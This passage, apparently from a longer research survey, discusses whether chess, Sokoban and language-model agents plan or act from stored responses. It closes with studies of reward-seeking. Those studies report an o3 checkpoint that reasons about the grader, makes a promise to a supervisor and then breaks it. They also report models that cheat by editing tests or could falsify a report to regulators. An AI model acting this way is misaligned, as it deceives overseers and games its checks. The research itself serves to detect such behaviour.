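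Interventions can also show what the program's choices imply about causes. A falling barometer is a good reason to use a cover, unless someone has pushed the needle down. To decide well in both cases, the program needs a policy that distinguishes a barometer that predicts rain from one that causes it.

Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent is optimal under all mixtures of local interventions, its decisions determine the causal structure and probabilities of every variable that affects its utility. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, its decisions determine an approximate model, whose error grows in proportion to the loss in utility when that loss is small. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find good decisions under each intervention.

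The theorem requires that the tester know the agent's utility function and that some change in the environment make a different decision best. It also holds only for "almost all" environments. It fails, for example, when a variable affects how much the outcome varies but not its average, because changing that variable never alters the best decision, so the agent's decisions can't reveal it. Finally, the decision must not affect the part of the environment that determines the utility. Covering a parcel doesn't change the weather, and sorting patients by risk doesn't change their health, but choosing a treatment does change their health. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't cover the medical assistant, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such decisions.

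If it does, an observer who knew how the assistant responded to every announced change could tell whether the assistant had model A or model B, which the observer could not tell from training behaviour alone. In practice, nobody can test every change. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to fewer changes to reveal only part of the causal model.

Adapting to changes also requires more knowledge than achieving many goals does. Suppose that whenever a street is flooded, its traffic is slow. To plan routes, a robot needs to know how likely each action is to lead it to a flooded, slow street, but not whether the flood causes the slow traffic. If someone pumps the water away, the robot needs to know whether the traffic will speed up, which depends on whether the flood was slowing it. *General agents contain world models* concludes that an agent can be optimal for every goal without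 this causal knowledge, but that an agent that adapts to every local change must have it.

A repertoire could meet even this stronger requirement. The sprinkler's probability, q, can take infinitely many values, so no finite table can list a response to each, but the program only has to store the number 0.375 and use a cover whenever q is higher. A set of such thresholds could handle the other changes too. These thresholds would encode the causal model, and the program would respond correctly to each announcement without predicting whether the parcel would get wet.

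## Chess and Sokoban networks on unfamiliar boards

The parcel program's threshold of 0.375 is easy to find because a programmer wrote it into the code. A trained neural network has no such labelled part. Its behaviour comes from millions of numbers that training has adjusted, and nobody decided whether they should form a repertoire or a planner. To find out which they form, researchers have studied networks that play chess without a search program and networks that solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. They have tested some of these networks on boards unlike any in training and looked for plans inside others.

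### A search engine copied into a network

The chess engine Stockfish searches through possible continuations and estimates the chance of winning after each move. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks to give the same estimates without searching. They took the positions from 10 million games on the chess site Lichess and ran Stockfish for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in each position. This produced about 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

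The largest network is a transformer with 270 million parameters in 16 layers. It receives a position s and a move a, and assigns a probability to each of 128 ranges for the chance of winning. Let f(s, a) be the mean of this distribution and Q(s, a) be Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning. Training brings f(s, a) closer to Q(s, a). To play a game, a short program computes f(s, a) with the network for every legal move and plays the move with the highest value.

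Stockfish, the planner, finds Q(s, a) by examining what could happen after the move. The network passes the position and the move through its 16 layers once, so it uses the same amount of computation for a simple recapture as for a long combination. Stockfish works out the consequences beforehand, and the network learns to go straight from the position and move to Stockfish's value. Training doesn't require the network to represent the positions in between, though it could.

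In this respect the network resembles the rats and simulated learners that store a value for each choice. Those learners had values only for places they had been, but the network also gives good values for new boards. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, finding every move of the solution, though only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in its training data. Stockfish solved 99.8% with the same time per move as when it labelled the data. The network's size also makes a literal lookup table implausible. The 15.3 billion estimates would take up about 13 gigabytes at seven bits each, while the network's parameters take up about one gigabyte.

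The network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, it was rated 412 points below the version of Stockfish it was trained to imitate. A gap of that size predicts a score of about 9% in games between the two.

The network also had help finishing games. The training data gave every forced checkmate a winning chance of 100%, so the network's scores barely distinguished a mate in three moves from a mate in five, and it sometimes drifted from one winning plan to another without carrying out either. When its top five moves all scored above 99%, the researchers used Stockfish to choose among them. A minimax program that gave all wins the same score could also put off winning, so the drifting may result as much from the scores as from the lack of search. It doesn't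 necessarily show that the network has no plan.

### Extra queens, shuffled pieces and 36 pawns

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of the same size on the same games, this time to name Stockfish's best move directly. To create a test set, they first removed about 2.5 million positions in which a player had more pieces of some type than at the start of a game, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions arise only when a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece. They also let the network choose illegal moves, to see whether it had learned the rules.

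| Boards | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, familiar pieces | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles, unfamiliar pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions, familiar pieces | 100% | 56.3% |
| Game positions, too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions, two bishops on one colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| 3–15 white knights and 2–4 rooks against a bare king | 90.2% | 2.0% |

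The network has evidently learned how each piece moves, and this carries over to unfamiliar boards. All its illegal moves in the unfamiliar puzzles were with pinned pieces, which a player may not move because this would expose the king. It usually followed this rule too, since 342 of those puzzles contained a pinned piece and it made only four illegal moves.

The quality of the network's moves is harder to judge from the table. A player with three queens or fifteen knights may have dozens of winning moves, so a move that differs from Stockfish's isn't necessarily bad. Puzzles are a fairer comparison because they usually have only one good move. On puzzles, the network agreed with Stockfish almost as often when the pieces were unfamiliar as when they were familiar.

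Its opening moves in Chess960 look more like a repertoire. This variant shuffles the pieces behind the pawns, giving 959 starting positions besides the usual one. In 695 of them (72%), the network moved the queen's pawn or its queenside neighbor two squares, as players often do in ordinary chess. Stockfish chose one of these two moves in 28% of the positions and pushed several other pawns about as often, depending on where the pieces stood.

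Whole games show how much worse the network plays on unfamiliar boards. Mészáros and colleagues entered it in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, with 100 games against each. The third tournament used Horde, a chess variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them.

| Game | Network's score | Place out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 61% | 3rd |
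| Chess960 | 36% | 5th |
| Horde | 15% | 6th |

For Chess960, full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides, so poor opening moves don't fully explain the drop from 61% to 36%. The weakened engines search from whatever position is on the board, so shuffling the pieces probably affects their play little. It may affect people more because, like the network, they rely on familiar patterns. On Lichess, the network was rated 1571 in Chess960 and 1550 in ordinary chess, but it faced different opponents in the two games, and the Chess960 opponents were more often human.

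In Horde, the network won 76 of 500 games. The paper's text gives 76 as the number of wins with Black alone, but the table of individual results shows 31 wins with White and 45 with Black, which also fits the overall score of 15%. The researchers find it notable that the network did better with Black, where the goal is new, than with White, where the goal is still checkmate. But Horde seems to favour Black at this level, since Black won 61% of the games among the five engines, a slightly bigger advantage than the network's. Capturing pieces also helps in ordinary chess, so a network that had learned no new goal could still win some games by taking pawns.

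Ordinary Stockfish couldn't play in the Horde tournament because its search aims at checkmate, and White has no king to checkmate. The researchers had to use Fairy-Stockfish, a version that includes the rules of chess variants. Like the minimax program with the usual tic-tac-toe rule written into its code, ordinary Stockfish searches thoroughly for a goal that no longer applies. Chess960 favours the planner over the network, but in Horde the network at least makes legal moves and sometimes wins, while a planner with the wrong goal has no valid target.

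Language models may show a similar decline on unfamiliar boards. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found that they played decently in positions like those probably in their training data, but that their ability to generalise was brittle. Some of the positions it treated as unfamiliar may have been in the training data. Mészáros and colleagues avoided this problem by filtering the data themselves.

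### A Sokoban network that waits before it pushes

In Sokoban, a player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there, and one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) introduced a network for games like this with no built-in planning procedure. The network has a memory and passes its information through the same layers several times before each move. The researchers relied on ordinary reinforcement learning to produce planning if planning was useful.

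In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a recurrent network on 900,000 Sokoban levels, each with four boxes and an 8-by-8-square area inside the outer walls. The network has three layers, which run three times per move, and only 1.29 million parameters. It received 10 points for finishing a level and 1 point for each box it put on a target, and it lost 0.1 points for every step.

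The Sokoban network's behaviour already suggested planning, because it performed better with extra time on the same board, which would not help a table of stored responses. During these extra "thinking steps", the network saw the board again without its chosen moves taking effect. Six thinking steps at the start of a level raised its success rate by 4.7%, and they helped more on levels with longer solutions. On levels that it solved only with this extra time, the network otherwise pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

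The network had also learned to gain thinking time by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box. It did this mostly in the first few steps of a level, even though every step lowered its score. Giving it six thinking steps at the start removed about three quarters of these early circles. New versions trained with a smaller penalty for standing still than for walking increasingly stood still instead.

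### Reading the plan and changing it

To find out what happens during this time, the researchers used probes. A probe is a small statistical model that predicts some fact from a network's activations, the numbers it computes while running. The most useful probe predicted, for each square, the direction in which a box would next leave it, if any. Together, these predictions form a plan for the whole level. The probe scored 86.4% on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly predicted moves, and it could predict at least 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. The plan got longer and more accurate during thinking steps, and it improved about 60% faster while the network was walking in circles than at comparable moments when it wasn't.

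A probe can also pick up information that the network doesn't use, so Taufeeque and colleagues changed the activations to make the arrow on a box's square point in a different direction. The box then went the new way in 49.3% of cases. Many failures were pushes that would obviously have ruined the level. The figure rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. A probe for the player's path was also fairly accurate, at 72.3%, but changing its arrows altered the player's movements in only 7.1% of cases. The box arrows seem to guide the network, while most of the information about the player's path may be a by-product.

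When the researchers forced a bad plan on the network and then stopped interfering, it usually worked out a better plan and followed it. A fixed script for the level wouldn't recover this way, though a large enough set of scripts might.

Bush, Chung and colleagues studied the same type of network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and concluded that it plans. They require a planner to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. In their examples, the arrows grow forward from boxes and backward from targets at the same time and meet in the middle, which the researchers compare to a search that works from both ends. In one level, the network starts with an obvious route for a box, but the route is blocked and the network replaces it with a longer one.

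Taufeeque and colleagues are more cautious. They define search as producing several plans, estimating the value of each, and choosing the best. They found one plan that changed over time, but no sign that the network held several at once or gave each a value. They have low confidence in this negative result because the network could use a kind of value they didn't look for. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examined the network's parts more directly and found that many represent a tendency to move in a particular direction, either soon or later on. This makes it unlikely that the plans exist only in the probes.

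I suspect most readers of both papers would say the two views differ less than they seem to, because a network can improve one plan step by step without keeping a list of alternatives.

A person who plans a drive by changing one route wherever it is blocked is still planning. But they could miss a much better route that starts in the opposite direction, which they would find by comparing complete routes.

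### Larger levels

The network's final stage accepts only boards of the training size, but its core can process boards of any size. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the final stage with probes that read the next move from the core, then tested the modified network on levels from other collections, some with more than four boxes.

| Size of level | Solved |
|---|---|
| No larger than in training | 221 of 486 (45%) |
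| Larger in one dimension | 38 of 203 (19%) |
| Larger in both dimensions | 64 of 484 (13%) |

The largest levels the Sokoban network solved had three to four times the area and number of boxes of the training levels. The researchers knew where to read the next move only because they had studied the network's internals, so this is good evidence that internal findings can help predict success on untried boards. Unfamiliar size may explain only part of the drop in success rate, because larger levels are usually harder and the substitute final stage agreed with the original on only 77.9% of moves in medium-difficulty levels.

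The researchers avoided the first of these problems with a simpler test, using zigzag levels that are long but straightforward. The network solved them up to a size of 15 by 15 and failed from 16 by 16 onwards, however many thinking steps it had. A textbook search program would need a little more time for the larger board but would still solve it. Whatever procedure the network uses to extend its plans has a limited reach, and tests on boards of the training size could not have revealed this limit.

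### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Ordinary chess puzzles can't show whether a network looks ahead, because a network could also solve them with a good enough sense of which moves look right. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, therefore examined the internal computations of Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. Leela normally combines its network with a search program, but they studied the network alone, which proposes a move after a single pass through its 15 layers.

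In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to the square g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should influence its decision to play the knight to g6. The researchers could test this because the network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. They ran it on a slightly altered board, copied the activations for one square into its run on the original board, and measured how much less likely the correct first move became.

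Replacing the tenth-layer activations for the square of the third move (White's second) was enough, on average, to lower the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the 61 squares not directly involved in the change or in the two white moves had less than a third of this effect on the log odds. The researchers also found a single number that controls how much information flows from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting it to zero would cut a 50% probability to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the third move's square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a network with random parameters.

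These results show that the network looks ahead in some positions, but not how often. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker network didn't. They followed only one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several lines.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that some of a chess network's activations carried information about moves as far ahead as the seventh, although the probe for that move was not very accurate. In puzzles with two good lines, disturbing the squares of one line often made the network choose the other, as one would expect if it had considered both.

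But Cruz also found that look-ahead depends heavily on the type of position. The part of the network that carries information back from the third move mattered most when the opponent's reply was a capture on the square of the first move. In puzzles where the reply went to a different square, no part of this kind had a strong effect. The original selection of puzzles had favoured sacrifices, which often lead to such captures. The first two moves went to the same square in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before selection. The network may therefore have several mechanisms for looking ahead, each suited to one kind of position. A mechanism that specialises in a familiar kind of position could easily fail on a board that doesn't fit any of those kinds.

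### Finding the right move and playing another

Even a working look-ahead mechanism may not determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, it would have chosen the winning move at a middle layer, but the last layers replaced that move with another. They call these puzzles "forgotten". They collected 8,648 under criteria similar to those of the earlier study, which gave 23,601 solved puzzles.

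The network could still work out these positions. The researchers kept only puzzles in which it would play the rest of the solution correctly once given the first move, and the tests for look-ahead gave similar, though somewhat weaker, results to those in the solved puzzles. But 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in about two thirds of them the network played a quiet move instead. Its last layers seem to bias it toward safe moves. When the researchers altered the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

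In these puzzles, the preference for safety overrides the look-ahead, much as habit kept the well-practised mice from using what they knew about the lever. But the preference isn't a defect in general. A player that used the network's second-to-last layer was rated 1670 in the researchers' tournament, compared with 2268 for the full network.

Leela's network learns to imitate the choices of a search program. To test whether it avoided these sacrifices because the search did too, Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles. On average, 93.1% of the search went to the correct move. The network would therefore have received the right answer if these positions had come up in training, but they most likely never did. A preference that was sensible on the training distribution carried over to positions where it was wrong.

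Anyone judging the network only by its moves in these puzzles would have concluded that it couldn't look ahead, although its look-ahead mechanism alone would have suggested that it would win. This conflict between mechanism and moves can arise even when there is almost nothing to calculate, as it does in a newer Leela network. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a position in which White can give checkmate immediately. The network gave the checkmating move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%, which the researchers traced to the weight it put on defence.

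### Repertoire, planner or something in between

Of these systems, the Sokoban network is the easiest to call a planner. It forms a plan before it acts, improves the plan when it has time and mostly follows it. On levels close to the training size, calling it a planner predicts behavior that a repertoire wouldn't lead us to expect, such as better performance when it waits before acting. But its goal and the rules of the puzzle are fixed in its parameters. If the rules changed so that boxes could be pulled, the network would have no input for the new rule, and there is no reason to expect that it would start pulling them.

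Leela's network works out some consequences in some positions, but other preferences can outweigh the result. The behaviour of the networks trained to copy Stockfish suggests that they learned general rules about how pieces move, and that their sense of good moves gets worse as boards become stranger. Jenner and colleagues suggest that Ruoss and colleagues' network may also look ahead internally, because it is similar to Leela's in design and strength. Until someone examines that network, "repertoire" is a reasonable description only if it includes rules general enough to cover millions of new boards.

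It is more accurate to describe these systems by degree than to label each a repertoire or a planner, but a single scale between the two would leave out too much. The description should cover both how far a system's choices depend on consequences it has worked out and on which boards this computation succeeds. Stockfish's choices depend almost entirely on such consequences in both ordinary chess and Chess960, yet its search is useless in Horde. The Sokoban network's planning extends to levels larger than any in training but fails in a zigzag one square too wide.

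For Leela, the second question is still open because all the studies of its look-ahead used ordinary chess puzzles. Researchers could repeat the tests on Chess960 positions. If the square of the third move stopped influencing the network's choice of move, but the network still made legal and sensible moves, its look-ahead would depend on familiar boards. If the influence remained, researchers would still have to check whether the last layers pass the right move on to the output.

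## Language models given altered tasks and altered beliefs

Leela's network sometimes found a winning sacrifice and then played a quiet move, so its failure in those puzzles didn't show that it couldn't find the win. A language model that fails in a new situation may only have lacked the ability to succeed, though it is more tempting to take the failure as proof that the model never had the goal. A delivery robot that can't climb kerbs will fail at many new addresses, however well it plans.

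Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it would achieve if it used all its ability. For a policy π with abilities c, on a task with return R, the score is:

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max E[R_πc] − E[R_π₀])

E[R_π] is the model's average return, and π₀ is a policy that acts at random. The maximum is over all policies πc with the same abilities as the model. A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A score above 1 means the tester underestimated the model's abilities.

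Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks, whose heights are spread evenly between 5 and 10 cm. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5 cm. A model that can measure blocks perfectly but averages 16.5 cm gains 1.5 cm over random choice out of a possible 2.5 cm, so it scores 0.6. The same average would earn a score of 1 if the model measured too badly to do any better.

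### Measuring blocks

To find out what a model is able to do, Everitt and colleagues split each task into parts and test the parts separately. Their tasks take place in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks:

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and stack the two tallest | Estimating a block's height |
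| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers that are as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them and picking the best |
| Plan and Execute | Divide the blocks in the same way and build the towers | The same, plus building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Do all this without knowing the heights | All of the above |

Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, and the model is told that it can measure again. In Plan and Execute, each action has a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and the reply has a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

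For Information Gathering, the researchers used simulation to estimate the best return within a model's ability. They took the true heights, added errors like those the model had made when it only had to estimate a height, and recorded the tower it would have built from those estimates. They did this 10,000 times for each setting.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but both still seemed to fall a little short when they had to measure blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built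 its towers without doing so.

This has a fairly small effect on the score. By a rough calculation, a model that could measure perfectly but measured each of five blocks only once would still build two-block towers of about 17.2 cm and score just under 0.9. The number of measurements shows the change in behaviour more clearly.

GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement but did no better than the other models at Plan and Execute, so their goal-directedness scores on that task were lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which Everitt and colleagues take as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. They also told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" in some runs and that its answer didn't matter in others. The model did better when encouraged and worse when discouraged, but even with encouragement it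 fell well short of its estimated ability.

All of these models are old now, and the method will probably stay useful longer than the rankings. The method relies on models trying harder at the small tasks than at the large ones. If a model is equally careless at both, the tester underestimates its ability and gives it full marks for goal-directedness. A model may also have a competing goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times.

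The score doesn't distinguish a model that measures once out of habit from a planner that weighs accuracy against effort and finds that more measuring isn't worthwhile. Making the measurements noisier might help separate the two. If the typical error rose from 10% to 20%, the planner should measure more often, while a model with the stored routine "measure everything once, then build" would still measure once.

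### A key with no door

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, changed the task in several ways and examined the model's internals. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model with public weights, move through square grids to a goal. The model received the whole grid as text and reasoned in writing before each move. The grids had sides of 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares and six densities of walls, from fully open to a maze with only one route. They generated ten grids for each combination of size and density and ran the model ten times on each grid, for a total of 3,000 runs.

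All of the model's moves on open grids were on a shortest path to the goal, compared with 66.6% in the densest mazes. Performance also fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest. A planner that makes mistakes in long calculations would show this pattern, but so would a simple rule like "move towards the goal and go round whatever is in the way", which is perfect on an open grid and gets worse as walls are added.

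The researchers then reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, transposed it, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes makes the task harder, and none made a statistically significant difference to any of their measures. A model that had learned to go down and to the right, because goals are often there, would have done worse on the changed grids, but a model following the simple rule would not have.

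The rule fails when the model has to move away from the goal first. In one set of grids, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key. It reached the goal in all 100 runs, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. But getting a key, opening a door and going to the goal is one of the most familiar sequences in video games, so the model may have memorized it.

Removing the door tests whether the model is just carrying out a stored sequence. The key is still there but has lost its value, much like food pellets that a rat no longer wants. Without the door, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, down from 100%, so it evidently wasn't just carrying out the sequence. But 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key, which still seemed to attract it.

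Only about 3% of the moves were non-optimal, so moves of this kind made up about 2% of the total. On an open grid, roughly half of all random moves bring a player closer to any particular square, so the chance baseline for the 75% is around 50%. The model may have crossed the key's square by accident in some of the 17%.

In a third set of grids, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal slightly less often than on matching grids without a key (71.4% compared with 75.5%), but with about 100 runs, a difference this small could be due to chance. Preferring the route with the key is not a mistake by itself, because a perfect planner could take either route.

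### The map inside the model

A model that makes a wrong move may be acting sensibly on a mistaken belief about where the walls are. To check for this, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to read the contents of each square from the model's activations just before it started to reason. A small neural network identified about 70% of squares correctly, and up to 75.7% on 11 by 11 grids, where a simpler linear probe identified only 39.1%. The neural network's map of the grid was still coarse. Its best guesses for the positions of the model and the goal were less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids, but it often missed walls.

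The researchers then worked out the best move on the decoded map. Averaged over grid sizes, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on this map, and so were 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid. They conclude that inaccurate beliefs explain a substantial share of the failures. But I expect some of this agreement by chance, since two of the four directions are often equally good on an open map.

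The real grid, at about 87%, also explained the moves slightly better than the decoded map did. The probe may have caused this difference, because it picks a single most likely square for the model and another for the goal, which discards any uncertainty the model had.

Another probe predicted the next ten moves at once from the model's activations. It got the next move right 66.5% of the time with activations from after the model's reasoning, compared with 41.5% with activations from before. For the next five moves, it did better with the earlier activations, but still got all five right only 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would get all five right 0.1% of the time, but that is easy to beat because routes often continue in a straight line. The Sokoban network's plans were much easier to read. A language model can also plan in its written reasoning, and a probe applied before the first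 word won't detect that planning.

It is also unclear whether the model uses the map. The researchers replaced activations with ones from a grid where the goal or the model was somewhere else. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, either where the text showed the grid or just before the move. Changing a single layer at the places where the probes had read the map had no effect on its choices.

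### A flawed planner or a mixture

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions don't always suppress this association. If so, the model chooses most of its moves by working out a route, but a key occasionally triggers a stored response. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, argues for describing language models in roughly this way, as collections of computations that become active in particular contexts and compete to influence what the model does.

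A planner could make the same moves if it valued keys a little as well as the goal, or if it believed the key might still be useful. Someone who finds a key in an escape room usually pockets it, and we wouldn't call that a failure to plan.

Some fairly easy experiments could help explain why the model makes detours to pick up keys, though the results might well be mixed. If the model values keys a little, it should pick them up when they are one step off its route and leave them when they are ten steps away. If it believes the key might be useful, telling it in the prompt that there are no doors should end the detours. If the word "key" triggers a stored response, calling the object a pebble should also end them, even if the pebble opens doors in other grids.

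### Teaching a model what its grader likes

Kenton and colleagues require that a system be aware of a change. In principle, this is easy to arrange with a language model, because one can just tell it. But a capable model may suspect a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.5 read that a grader and the users wanted different styles of code, decided this was a test, and wrote what the users wanted.

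The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wanted to measure reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model does what it believes its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves exactly like one that tries to do what the developers want. Broader training helped in CoinRun but may not help here, because a model that correctly anticipates its grader gets high reward in every training situation, so training doesn't penalise it.

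To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs by training them on invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and style guides. They made two copies of each model. The first copy's documents described OpenAI's grader as rewarding a certain feature and some other authority as preferring its opposite. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. They trained each copy on about 9,200 documents, half about each authority. The documents described only the authorities' preferences and never showed an AI model acting on them, so there was no behaviour to imitate.

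Naming two authorities solved a problem from earlier trials. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership and then given it documents saying that European Union law favoured a certain way of writing lists in code. The model inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Documents saying that the leadership wants the opposite prevent this inference.

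Let R(G, D) be how often a model's code has the feature when the grader wants G and the other authority wants D. The measure is:

Δ = logit R(feature, opposite) − logit R(opposite, feature)

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). Δ is positive if the model sides with the grader. The features were matters of style with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. The other authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European law.

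### The results for o3

The researchers applied this to four checkpoints (copies saved at different stages) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users against the leadership, the gap changed little. The increase was clear on short Python problems but weaker and more mixed on two other sets of tasks.

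They then replaced quotation marks with honesty. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while the leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its task. The figures show how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
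|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke the promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, so the main effect came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. The early checkpoint became more honest in both conditions, perhaps because all the documents discussed honesty. In a second test, where the model could falsify a report to regulators, the gap between conditions was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

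The method also gave sensible answers for models whose preferences the researchers knew more about. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the leadership or users, respectively. The method identified the first two correctly on all four sets of tasks, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of them. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, supplied another version that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. This version shifted towards the grader's preferred way of writing lists by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. A similar version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

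### Whether stored responses could explain it

The design resembles the devaluation experiments with rats. The model first learned to do coding tasks and later read about what the grader scores highly. It received no reward for acting on this information before the test, so to change its behaviour in the right direction, it had to combine the information with its existing coding skills.

A repertoire of responses to coding tasks would not explain this. The two copies had the same training up to the documents, faced the same tasks, and read equally many documents in favour of each style. They differed only in the authority that the documents attached to each style. Better absorption of documents by the late checkpoint does not seem to explain the result either, since that checkpoint did not respond more strongly when the documents were about users and the leadership.

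However, a single general rule of recalling what the grader likes and doing it would be enough for the quotation marks. A model with this rule wouldn't have to predict anything, much like the mouse's network that read a card and went to the side the card named. The rule can handle changes in what the grader likes, but it could fail if pleasing the grader took several steps that nobody had described.

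The promise is better evidence of planning, because in one transcript the late checkpoint predicted consequences and then chose between actions. It noted that the leadership objects to broken promises and considered admitting that it couldn't finish. It then wrote, "Would grader mark that as a pass?", predicted that the unit tests would fail, and decided to make the promise and break it. However, the researchers picked this transcript because it was striking, and they warn that a model's written reasoning often doesn't match what it does.

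The result is also harder to interpret than the one with rats, because training on documents changes the model's parameters. The tested model is therefore no longer the frozen policy the researchers wanted to learn about. They have to assume that the documents changed only the intended beliefs, and they did not compare the models before and after on a broad range of unrelated tasks. Differences in how believable the documents were could also favour one authority, although this wouldn't explain a change between checkpoints trained on the same documents.

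Højmark and colleagues list several other limits. The evidence for an increase comes from one training run of one family of models, and mostly from short programming tasks. Models didn't always recall the documents during harder tasks. The researchers also had to revise the documents and the training recipe many times, so if the method finds nothing in a new model, it may be unclear whether that's because the model isn't reward-seeking or because the documents didn't work.

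In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo may really be less reward-seeking than o3 was. The result is at least a reason not to assume that every such training run has the same effect.

### More varied training

Such differences may arise from how varied the training was. The post *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to support the hypothesis that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely.

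*Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) summarises the reasoning. In each kind of task, a model may act on any of several motivations. When a behaviour earns high reward, the model gets better at it, and the motivation behind it grows stronger while the others weaken. Both effects carry over to other tasks to the extent that those tasks are similar to the original one.

Suppose a model has 1,000 rounds of training, divided equally among several environments. Each round adds one point of strength to a trick that works only in that round's environment. It adds only a tenth of a point to reward-seeking, but that gain carries over to every environment. Reward-seeking also starts 20 points behind, because the model's reasoning rarely involves graders at first.

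| Environments | Strength of each local trick | Strength of reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 80 |
| 10 | 100 | 80 |
| 20 | 50 | 80 |
| 100 | 10 | 80 |

Total training is the same in every row, but reward-seeking overtakes the tricks at 13 environments. If reward-seeking started 80 points behind, it would need more than 50 environments. *Physics of RL* similarly finds that greater variety can make up for a lower initial probability of reward-seeking.

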